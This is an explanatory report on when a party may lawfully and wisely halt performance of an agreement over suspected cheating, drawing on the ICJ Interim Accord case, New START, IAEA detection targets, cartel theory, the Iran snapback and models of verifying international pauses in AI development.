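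Greece denied breaking the Accord, but argued that any breach was justified because the other side had broken its own promises. It relied on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, on countermeasures, and on the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, a Roman law doctrine that a party need not perform if the other side has not. Scholars and governments disagree about whether the doctrine applies between states. If it does, a government might be able to withhold performance without the Vienna Convention's notice or three-month wait.

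In *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), the International Court of Justice examined the breaches Greece alleged against the country now called North Macedonia. It held that Greece had not met its burden of proving a failure to negotiate. The two sides had not settled their dispute over the country's name in 16 years, but the Court found that this did not prove bad faith. North Macedonia had been willing to put a mediator's proposal to a referendum, and Greece had rejected the proposal. The Court also found the evidence about school textbooks and hostile billboards insufficient.

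The Court did find that the neighbour's army had used a symbol forbidden by the Accord, but did not consider this a material breach. The army had stopped using the symbol in 2004, four years before Greece's objection, so Greece could not claim in 2008 to be trying to end its use. The Court held by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken the Accord, according to the International Law Observer.

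The judges did not decide whether the Roman doctrine belongs to international law, because Greece had not met even its own proposed conditions. In his separate opinion, *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), Judge Simma agreed with rejecting all three defences. In the French text, *Opinion individuelle de M. le juge Simma* (2011), he complained that the Court had missed a chance to settle the point. A later article, *Reactions to Non-Performance of Treaties in International Law* (2012), allows the doctrine a limited role where the other side has a lawful reason for not performing. Neither Article 60 nor countermeasures would help there, because there has been no breach. A state whose inspectors cannot travel during an epidemic might want such a defence, but it could not count on a court accepting it.

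### When refusing inspection is itself a breach

The Interim Accord shows how hard it can be to prove a violation after the fact. Negotiators can make this easier by requiring states in the treaty to admit inspectors. A state that turns inspectors away without a valid excuse then breaks the treaty, whatever they would have found. The other side has to prove only the refusal, which is usually well documented. The interwar naval treaties had no such requirement, so a government could keep inspectors out of its shipyards without committing a violation.

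But the refusal does not prove that the state is hiding weapons, and it does not automatically justify dropping every obligation. A counterparty that relies on Article 60 still has to show that the inspection provision was essential, and one that takes countermeasures has to keep them proportionate. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, tested these distinctions.

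The treaty took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons. Satellites could count missile silos, but inspections let each side check how many warheads were on a particular missile.

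In March 2020 the United States and Russia stopped inspections because of COVID-19, and neither was in breach. By 2022 the United States wanted to resume. That August Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt under a treaty provision for exceptional circumstances, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching the United States on equal terms. The United States replied that nothing prevented them from travelling. Russia then postponed a November meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty.

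On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to meet in the commission within the required time. The department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022, but that Russia had probably not gone far above it. In this report's terms, the United States had established a violation of the inspection duty but had not verified compliance with the warhead limit.

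Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. He linked the decision to Western support for Ukraine, including attacks on Russian strategic bomber bases. The Russian foreign ministry accused the United States of its own violations and said that circumstances had fundamentally changed since the signing. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause allowing one side to suspend it, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia's law on the suspension took effect within days, so Russia did not wait the three months in Article 65 either. Its claim to urgency was weak because it also promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits until 2026.

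The United States chose countermeasures. In March 2023 it withheld its twice-yearly data after Russia refused to provide its own. From 1 June it stopped sending most treaty notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas, and withheld technical data from missile tests. It told Russia in advance, described the measures as proportionate and reversible, and offered to lift them if Russia complied. Both countries continued to announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

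The American response closely followed the International Law Commission's conditions. Russia had withheld information and access, so the United States withheld the same but said it would keep to the numerical limits. It could have claimed that Russia's refusal was a material breach and suspended the whole treaty, which would have freed both countries to deploy more warheads. That would have been harder to justify without evidence that Russia had exceeded the limits, and it might have made Russia more likely to exceed them.

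The countermeasures left each side knowing less about the other's forces, so Russia also had less evidence that the United States was keeping its promise. They did not bring inspectors back, and Russia never resumed performance. A proportionate response was easy to defend legally, but it gave Russia little reason to change course once Russia no longer valued the inspections.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had signed no such agreement when the treaty ended. President Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament later that month that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. New START no longer requires either country to limit its warheads or admit inspectors.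 Either can therefore stop observing the limits without having to find a breach, notify the other, or respond in proportion.

### Competition law and joint AI pauses

Private AI developers face another obstacle, because an agreement to slow down may be unlawful even if everyone keeps it. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A standard example is an agreement between competitors to produce less, which courts usually condemn "per se", without considering whether the benefits outweigh the harm. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm.

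Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to a pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training and deploying it. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting certain safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the developers come to pause:

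- A developer that decides alone to pause raises little concern, even if public pressure influenced it, because the law requires an agreement.
- Developers that sign a contract to pause together take a considerable risk. A court could treat the contract as a restriction on output and condemn it per se.
- Developers could each sign a separate contract with the same independent auditor, and promise to pause when it reports a dangerous model at any of them. One company's failed test would still stop another company's work, but objective tests and an independent auditor would give them an argument for the rule of reason.
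- Developers that pause because legislation requires it do not violate antitrust law.

OpenAI's charter shows how small the difference can be between acting alone and making an agreement. The company promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, and to start assisting it. Felstead thinks OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but that assisting the rival would presumably need the rival's consent, which might create an unlawful agreement between the two companies.

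These are predictions from cases about other industries. Courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when competitors must cooperate for a product to exist at all, as sports teams must agree on the rules of a game. Felstead also argues for legal reform, including clearer guidance from regulators, and notes that fear of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation that a court might allow.

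Pausing alone is the safest legal choice for a developer, but it gives little protection against cheating. The developer can resume whenever it likes, without a written demand or proof of a breach, because neither it nor its rivals have promised anything. For the same reason, it has no right to inspect their data centres or ask for assurance that they have paused. A contract could create those rights, but courts generally will not enforce an illegal one. Collecting evidence of compliance can cause further trouble, because rivals may reveal commercially sensitive plans. An auditor could reduce that risk by reporting only whether each developer was complying. A statutory pause would remove the problem of an unlawful agreement, and the legislature could let government inspectors enter data centres.

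## How much doubt, and how little time, justify a halt

A party with a legal right to stop still has to decide whether stopping is wise. That depends on how likely the counterparty is to be cheating and how much harm a wrong decision either way would do.

Let B be the cost of halting against a counterparty that is complying, and D the cost of continuing to supply one that is cheating. If p is the chance of cheating, continuing has an expected cost of pD and halting has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Halting is cheaper when pD is greater than (1 − p)B, which gives

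p > B/(B + D)

Suppose B is 20 and D is 80, which makes the threshold 20 per cent. In the invented figures for refused inspections, the chance of cheating after a refusal was 25 or 14 per cent, depending on how often honest parties refuse. At 25 per cent, the expected loss is 20 from continuing and 15 from halting, so the supplier should halt. At 14 per cent, the expected losses are about 11 and 17, so it should continue.

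At a given level of suspicion, the decision depends only on the ratio of D to B, so the supplier can often decide without measuring either cost exactly. It should halt if D is more than three times B at a suspicion of 25 per cent, or more than six times B at 14 per cent.

D covers only the harm that a halt would prevent, which may be far less than all the harm a cheat could do. If a country is secretly enriching uranium, cutting off its fuel oil does not stop the centrifuges. By halting, the supplier avoids rewarding the country and may put some pressure on it, but D should include the harm from a nuclear weapon only to the extent that the halt makes the weapon less likely.

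B includes any legal liability. A state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken suspicion itself breaks international law. If this liability added 20 to B, the threshold would rise to 33 per cent, and a suspicion of 25 per cent would no longer be enough. A company that may lawfully suspend deliveries on reasonable grounds does not face this liability, so it can sensibly stop on weaker evidence than a government.

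### Waiting for evidence, and losing it

The formula treats the choice as now or never, but a supplier can often wait for better evidence. Suppose it suspects cheating at 25 per cent, and inspectors will visit in a month. They catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest party 10 per cent of the time. If the counterparty is cheating, 8 of the 80 points of harm will happen before they arrive. The supplier plans to halt only if they raise an alarm. Its expected cost is the sum of:

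- 0.25 × 8 = 2, for harm during the month
- 0.25 × 0.2 × 72 = 3.6, for a cheat that the inspectors miss
- 0.75 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.5, for a false alarm.

The total expected harm from waiting is 7.1 points, less than half that from halting at once. Waiting is better unless a month of cheating would do more than 47.5 of the 80 points of harm. A violation that a cheat can complete in a few weeks may therefore justify an immediate halt, even though the same suspicion of a slower violation would justify waiting.

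Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A supplier that halts deliveries when suspicion exceeds 20 per cent would still halt them after an inspection that could lower suspicion only from 80 to 76 per cent, as in the example about searches in Iraq. Asking the counterparty for an explanation takes little effort. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), which distinguishes intentional from unintentional breaches of arms control agreements, raising the issue should resolve the unintentional ones.

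A halt can also destroy evidence. The counterparty may respond by expelling inspectors, as North Korea did in December 2002, and the halting party then loses information whether or not the counterparty was cheating. If M is the expected cost of that loss, the threshold becomes

p > (B + M)/(B + D)

Suppose a halt has an even chance of getting the inspectors expelled, and their expulsion would mean a loss of 20. The expected loss, M, is then 10, and the threshold rises from 20 to 30 per cent. If M is as large as D, no suspicion is strong enough to justify a halt. That could happen if the inspectors are watching something more dangerous than the suspected violation. M is smaller if the counterparty has already shut the inspectors out, because it has less access left to withdraw.

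A counterparty that knows the supplier wants to keep its inspectors in place can threaten to expel them whenever a halt is under discussion. If the supplier always gives way, the counterparty loses its reason to comply. The supplier may therefore have to accept some risk of losing its inspectors to keep the threat of a halt believable.

### When the harm would be catastrophic

The threshold of doubt that justifies a halt falls as D rises. If B is 20 and D is a million, it is 0.002 per cent. As SIPRI pointed out, total certainty about compliance is unobtainable, so a party facing a catastrophic D would seem to have reason to halt at any time and, by the same reasoning, should never have entered the arrangement.

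The argument for a halt is strong when the delivery itself creates the danger. A government that refuses to ship plutonium to a buyer whose compliance it cannot verify loses a sale and some goodwill, but its refusal is unlikely to cause a disaster comparable to one caused by misuse of the plutonium.

The case for halting on slight doubt is much weaker if a halt could cause the same catastrophe. Suppose that cheating, if left alone, has a 5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, and that a halt would remove that risk but have a 1 per cent chance of starting a war itself. If the chance of cheating is 10 per cent, continuing carries a 0.5 per cent risk of war and halting a 1 per cent risk. Continuing is safer however terrible the war would be, because the harm would be the same in either case. Halting becomes safer only when the chance of cheating is above 20 per cent.

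A very large D also makes the decision depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. If the threshold is 0.2 per cent, suspicions of 0.1 and 0.5 per cent require opposite choices, and no realistic inspection could tell them apart. Nobody knows the chance that stopping would start a war either, so the uncertainty alone is not a reason to stop.

### Detecting a violation in time

How much doubt justifies a halt depends on when the halt happens. Once the time to respond has run out, a halt prevents little, so a party that waits for proof may get it too late to use it. Inspectorates therefore set targets for speed as well as accuracy.

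*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the IAEA's targets at the time for how soon inspectors should detect the sudden diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. A quantity is significant if the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from it. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. The table compares the targets with the agency's estimates of how long it takes to turn the material into bomb parts.

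| Material | Target for detection | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 1 month | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 3 months | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, or thorium | 1 year | 3–12 months |

Inspectors who took all the time allowed would not find the diversion until the parts were ready or later. Visiting more often than the target requires would help, but a state that knows the schedule can divert material just after the inspectors leave. Even if the state chose the day at random, inspectors who came every 30 days would have only a one-in-three chance of arriving within ten days of the diversion.

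Cochran, who worked on nuclear issues for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the estimate of 7–10 days for metal is reasonable. He calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He finds the one-month target puzzling, and argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, because the IAEA's staff would not have time to report to its board and the board would not have time to report to the UN Security Council. He adds that inspections were less frequent than the targets implied, because the agency was short of resources and member countries resisted. His paper is a conference draft by a critic of the system, but the mismatch between targets and conversion times comes from the IAEA's own figures.

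More frequent inspections would not solve the problem at some plants, because the accounts are too imprecise. According to Cochran, a small reprocessing plant, extracting plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, would typically have an unexplained difference of half to one significant quantity in its annual plutonium accounts. A state could hide a diversion of that size among ordinary measurement errors.

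Inspectors have more time if they can detect preparations. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that concluded a state could build a simple reprocessing plant in four to six months and produce its first 10 kilograms of plutonium metal about a week after starting it up. Discovering the construction site could give other governments months to respond, while discovering the missing fuel after the plant opened might give them days. The IAEA now defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on the path to a weapon, so it can plan to detect other steps as well as the diversion itself.

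The targets also vary with trust. The IAEA could accept slower detection in a state where it had found no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This is reasonable because such a state is less likely to be cheating or to have a hidden plant ready to use the material.

Negotiators can save time by deciding in advance what a refused inspection means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could make refusal a breach in itself and also presume that the refusing party has broken the substantive rules. That presumption would save more time, but it would produce false alarms if honest parties often refuse.

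### After detection

Even early detection is of little use if nobody can respond effectively. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of being caught deters only a violator that expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He returned to the problem in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961).

Iklé doubted that world opinion would do much, because the public's memory is short. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, summarises his other reasons for pessimism. The injured government might not want to endanger more promising long-term policies over a violation it could no longer undo, and economic and political sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures.

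Iklé divided those military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures re-create the military situation that existed before the agreement. A violator that expects nothing worse gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off than before if caught, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures go further, for example by building up forces until the violator is weaker than it would have been without the agreement. He thought these would deter better, but they require the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

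A halt in deliveries is usually restorative, since it takes away the benefit of the bargain without adding a penalty. But Iklé's comparison leaves out what a violator loses if it valued the agreement. In the invented payoffs for fuel deliveries, a counterparty gets 3 if it complies, 5 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 0 if it cheats and the supplier cuts it off. A halt can therefore deter cheating without any further punishment. Iklé's objection is much stronger when the violator would be glad to see the agreement end, as some American officials feared was true of Russia and the INF Treaty.

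Roberts found that governments had more ways to respond than they had four decades earlier. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of which had their own procedures for handling suspected breaches. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, credited sanctions with helping bring its leaders to a deal in the 1990s.

Roberts also found new obstacles. Governments often do little about violations that don't threaten them. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's breaches, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's. Allies may also doubt the evidence. The Reagan administration failed to persuade many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. If a response needs allies, the response window must also allow time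 to convince them.

### Li Gan's model of an AI pause

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* combines these questions of evidence, time and response in a model of an AI pause between two countries. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, released the paper as a preprint in November 2026. The model's inputs are illustrative. Several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose without evidence how much the countries value survival and control of AI. The model can show how the length of an agreement depends on its conditions, but the dates it produces are not forecasts.

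One country leads and the other is six months behind. If the leader halts alone, it stays ahead for 12 months. At first the follower owes 81 per cent of its progress to learning from the leader, which closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. That help shrinks as the gap does. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time divided by its original lag is

(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

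where u is the speed at which it gains by learning from the leader, divided by the speed of its own research, at the moment of the halt. When u is 3.9, the ratio is about 2, so a six-month lag becomes a 12-month wait. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six months.

Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their most capable AI systems but continue safety research. Each can then keep the pause or secretly break it. The payoffs before the cost of monitoring are the same for both:

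| What happens | Payoff to the country | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other does not respond | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Each calculation multiplies the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe by the value of what the country would then have, and subtracts the country's costs. Survival is worth 1 and control of AI is worth 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, but if one races while the other stays paused, the one that races gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races, and 40 per cent if both race.

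Monitoring produces findings about a cheat at an average rate of m per month. If a finding arrives within the response window of w months, the other country restarts development, and both end up in the race. The cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw). Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w. The 0.383 is Gan's measure of temptation, the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. A stronger temptation or a shorter window requires more monitoring.

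Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the amount it gains when both pause instead of racing, so m cannot exceed about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

The window starts at 12 months and shrinks because computing power doubles every six months during the pause. The trailing country can therefore catch up faster if it starts cheating later, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

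| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings per month needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The two countries would agree to pause no later than month 18.9. By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would do better to race, for a payoff of 1.0. Inspectors could meet a fixed standard for detection and still discover cheating too late. If the follower began cheating at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would meet a one-year standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader 8.61 months after it began cheating.

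The date moves a great deal when the inputs change:

- Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, and the model no longer applies.
- Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.
- If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, the date falls to month 14.8. With a two-month delay it falls to month 10.9.
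- If computing power doubles every three months, the date is also month 10.9.
- If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, the date moves to month 25.5.

In the model, agreement is harder between rivals that are closer together. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. The leader might also cheat, and Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If that time shrinks too, because a leader can win with a year's worth of full-speed progress, the last date falls to month 12.4.

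### Why 32 per cent detection can be enough

At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat within the 12-month window. That is enough to deter cheating because a country that gets caught loses its whole gain of 1.5 from the agreement, while one that escapes gains only 0.7 more than it would by complying. The expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, compared with 2.5 from complying.

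This works only if governments see the payoffs as Gan sets them. A government that cheats anyway, because it misjudges the odds or cares more about control, will succeed 68 per cent of the time. Better monitoring would lower that figure, but even if the countries spent their whole gain from the pause on monitoring at the outset, they would have only a 49 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time.

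A year without a finding therefore provides little reassurance. If a country initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the other was cheating throughout, such a year would lower that estimate only to about 15 per cent.

The model also assumes that every finding is true. Baker and colleagues report that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements, so real findings may be false. If false alarms are possible, a country that receives a finding has to apply the threshold formula. For a country that has paused development, a halt means restarting it. If the other side is cheating, restarting raises the country's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0, so D is 0.4. If the other side is honest and the restart sets off a race, the country's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0, so B is 1.5. The threshold probability of cheating is therefore 1.5/1.9, or 79 per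 cent.

An alarm may leave the probability of cheating below the threshold for restarting. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the other side is cheating, and the monitors catch a cheat 32 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest party 1 per cent of the time. An alarm would then be right 78 per cent of the time, just short of the threshold, so the country should seek confirmation before it restarts. But if confirmation takes a month, the last date for an agreement falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8, as it would with any other one-month delay.

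Gan's payoffs are also relevant to the claim that a catastrophic risk justifies a halt whenever there is any doubt. Restarting in response to cheating doubles the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 40 per cent, and a country does it only to recover its share of control. If the risks are instead those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting even after proof of cheating. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. The leader's threat to restart would become credible only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race safe enough. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement would then be possible until month 10.4.

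How long the leader can wait before responding depends on what it loses if the follower overtakes it. Gan treats being overtaken as the loss of the leader's strategic position. Yet in the same model, when a follower cheats from the first day and overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months, the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. The leader has to respond before the follower catches up if even a temporary lead is dangerous, but it can wait for better evidence if only the final result matters.

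## How large, how long and how reversible a halt should be

The threshold formula applies to a single decision to halt or continue. When deliveries recur, the supplier's response to one alarm also affects whether the counterparty complies afterwards. A halt that is too short may leave cheating profitable, and one that is too long can ruin an arrangement that both sides were complying with.

### Halting when nobody has cheated

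Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels, whose members agree to produce less so that they can charge more. In the model, each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it cannot tell whether a low price means that a rival has secretly sold more than its share or that demand has fallen. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, the firms abandon their limits for a fixed time and then return to them. The prospect of this price war stops every firm from cheating, but price wars still break out when demand falls. The firms cannot safely skip them, because if they excused every low price, any firm could sell more and blame the market.

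The same reasoning applies to a supplier of fuel. Suppose an honest counterparty sets off an alarm in 5 per cent of months and a cheating one in 25 per cent, and both sides stop performing for T months after each alarm. With the payoffs used earlier, the counterparty gets 3 in a month of compliance, 5 in a month of cheating and 0 in a halted month. An honest counterparty has an average of 0.05T halted months for every month of deliveries, so in the long run it gets 3/(1 + 0.05T) a month. A persistent cheat gets 5/(1 + 0.25T). The supplier gets 3 in a month of honest dealing and −2 in a halted month.

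| Length of each halt | Honest counterparty's average | Cheating counterparty's average | Supplier's average if the counterparty is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 months | 2.73 | 3.33 | 2.55 |
| 4 months | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.17 |
| 6 months | 2.31 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| 12 months | 1.88 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Once a halt lasts four months, a side no longer gains more by cheating than by complying. Longer halts deter cheating more strongly, but both sides lose more from them. If the four-month rule deters all cheating, every halt is a false alarm, and these halts stop deliveries for one month in six.

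Each of those halts fails the threshold test on its own, since the supplier has good reason to think that the counterparty is complying. The supplier halts anyway because the counterparty would start cheating if alarms had no consequences. When an alarm sounds, both sides would rather skip the halt, so a supplier that decides case by case will be tempted to skip it. Fixing the halt's length in advance makes that harder.

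Longer halts cannot always make up for poor monitoring. If a is the monthly chance of a false alarm and b is the monthly chance of catching a cheat, the halt must last at least 2/(3b − 5a) months. With b at 25 per cent and a at 1 per cent, just under three months is enough. If a rises to 15 per cent, the denominator is zero and no length works, because an honest party suffers too many halts to gain from its honesty.

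The supplier can also vary the size of a halt. If it withholds only part of the fuel and leaves the counterparty with 1.5 in a halted month, the halt has to last ten months instead of four. An honest counterparty averages 2.5 either way. A partial halt may still be better if it keeps ships, staff and inspectors in place, because deliveries can then restart more quickly.

Communication may prevent some halts. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, examines cartels whose members report their own sales to one another. Nobody can check the reports at the time, but the true figures come out later. Spector finds that such reports may let the firms correct an unexpected shift in market shares without a price war. A supplier could similarly ask the counterparty to explain an alarm and make up any shortfall. This is more likely to work if later records would expose a lie.

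### Why permanent punishment is a poor rule

Ending deliveries for good after the first alarm would deter cheating. In the same example, a cheat would last four months on average and collect 20, while an honest counterparty would last 20 months and collect 60. But an arrangement with an honest counterparty would have a 46 per cent chance of ending within a year. With four-month halts, the honest counterparty would collect the same 60 in about two years, and deliveries would continue after that.

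Permanent punishment makes more sense when false alarms are very rare. If the chance of a false alarm were one in a thousand each month, an honest arrangement would have an 89 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Permanent punishment may also be the right response to a proven violation so dangerous that the supplier cannot risk another. That would be termination after a finding, which should require much stronger evidence than an alarm.

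### How one error echoes

The halts in Green and Porter's model end on schedule. Trouble can last much longer if each side responds to the other's latest move. Tit for tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's 1980 computer tournament on cooperation, begins by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did last. If two parties both follow it and A halts by mistake, they take turns punishing each other:

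| Month | Both follow tit for tat | Both follow a contrite version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both perform | Both perform |
| 2 | A halts by mistake | A halts by mistake |
| 3 | B halts in reply | B halts in reply |
| 4 | A halts in reply | Both perform |
| 5 | B halts in reply | Both perform |

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared ways of stopping the echo of retaliation that a single mistake can set off. One is generosity, which means sometimes overlooking the other player's failure to cooperate. If both players overlook one failure in ten, a mistake leads to nine retaliations on average. If they overlook one in three, the average falls to two, but deliberate cheating also goes unpunished more often.

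A contrite player does not retaliate against a punishment that its own error provoked. In the table, A recognises that it started the trouble and accepts B's halt in month 3, so the halts end there. Wu and Axelrod found that generosity works very well when the other players have not adapted to errors, but that contrition restores cooperation even faster when they have.

The errors in their study are slips in carrying out a choice, and the party that slipped can recognise them. In a false alarm, the mistake is the supplier's, and the suspected party has nothing to be contrite about. If the supplier later learns of its mistake, contrition would mean resuming deliveries and accepting whatever the counterparty withheld in the meantime, without a new halt in reply. Neither side can do its part if they disagree about who began the exchange.

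### Instalments and escrow

A supplier can also limit its losses before there is any sign of non-compliance. Suppose it has promised goods worth 120, and the counterparty must do its part after receiving them. If the supplier sends everything at once, it risks all 120. If it sends equal instalments and checks compliance after each, it risks 40 before it notices a failure with three instalments, or 10 with twelve.

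Smaller instalments help only if checks also become more frequent. A supplier that ships monthly but checks once a quarter can hand over three instalments, worth 30, before it finds out that the counterparty has stopped complying. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest party, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3 per cent with three checks and 11 per cent with twelve. Some deliveries are also hard to divide. A nuclear reactor produces no electricity until it is complete, so most of its value arrives with the last parts.

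Once the supplier has sent the twelfth and last instalment, it has nothing left to withhold, so the counterparty can keep that instalment without doing its part. A supplier that foresees this may refuse to send it. The eleventh then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier instalment, back to the first. In practice, the two sides often have other business with each other or do not know which delivery will be the last, which gives the counterparty a reason to keep doing its part. The supplier can also reduce its possible loss by making the final instalment smaller.

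Escrow can protect the supplier on the final instalment. The buyer pays into an account that a neutral agent controls, and the agent pays the supplier once the goods arrive. This works well when the agent only has to confirm a delivery. If payment depends on whether the buyer has a secret weapons programme, the agent faces the same uncertainty as the supplier, and the contract has to specify who gets the money when the evidence is inconclusive. A state cannot put restraint, such as not testing a missile, into escrow, because there is nothing for an agent to hold.

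A party can instead deposit something that it will forfeit if it fails to perform. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) includes such "hostages for performance" among the extensions of the basic theory of cooperation. In the fuel example, a forfeit of 10 after each alarm would deter cheating as effectively as a four-month halt. An honest counterparty would still average 2.5, but fuel would keep flowing. If the supplier received the forfeit, it would have a reason to raise false alarms, so an independent body should decide whether an alarm is valid, or the money should go to someone else.

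### Snapback and Iran

The parties to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), tried to make a halt to sanctions relief hard to block. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspections. In return, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231, which also contained the snapback clause.

Under the clause, any participant could notify the Council that it believed another was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions relief in place, or the sanctions returned. A permanent member can normally use its veto to block sanctions, but here it could restore them by vetoing that resolution. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto.

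The mechanism ran automatically once a government chose to start it, and a government could do so if it believed Iran had failed to perform. Iran had accepted in advance that it could lose sanctions relief without a court or the Security Council finding a violation.

The clause first caused a dispute in 2020, when the United States invoked it two years after leaving the deal. The remaining participants argued that a government outside the deal had no right to do so, and the UN Secretary-General declined to act while the question was unsettled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Drafters should therefore specify who may start an automatic mechanism and what happens if that party leaves.

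In July 2019 the IAEA verified that Iran had exceeded the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran argued that the other parties had not preserved the deal's benefits after the American withdrawal. In February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Iran had cut back inspections well before anyone succeeded in using snapback, the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions.

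Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. The clause was due to expire on 18 October, so they had to start by 18 September for the 30 days to run in time. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on inspections on 9 September, but the three governments did not consider its response sufficient.

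Ten days later, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions relief. A Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deadline to April 2026 also failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran then moved to suspend its new agreement with the inspectors.

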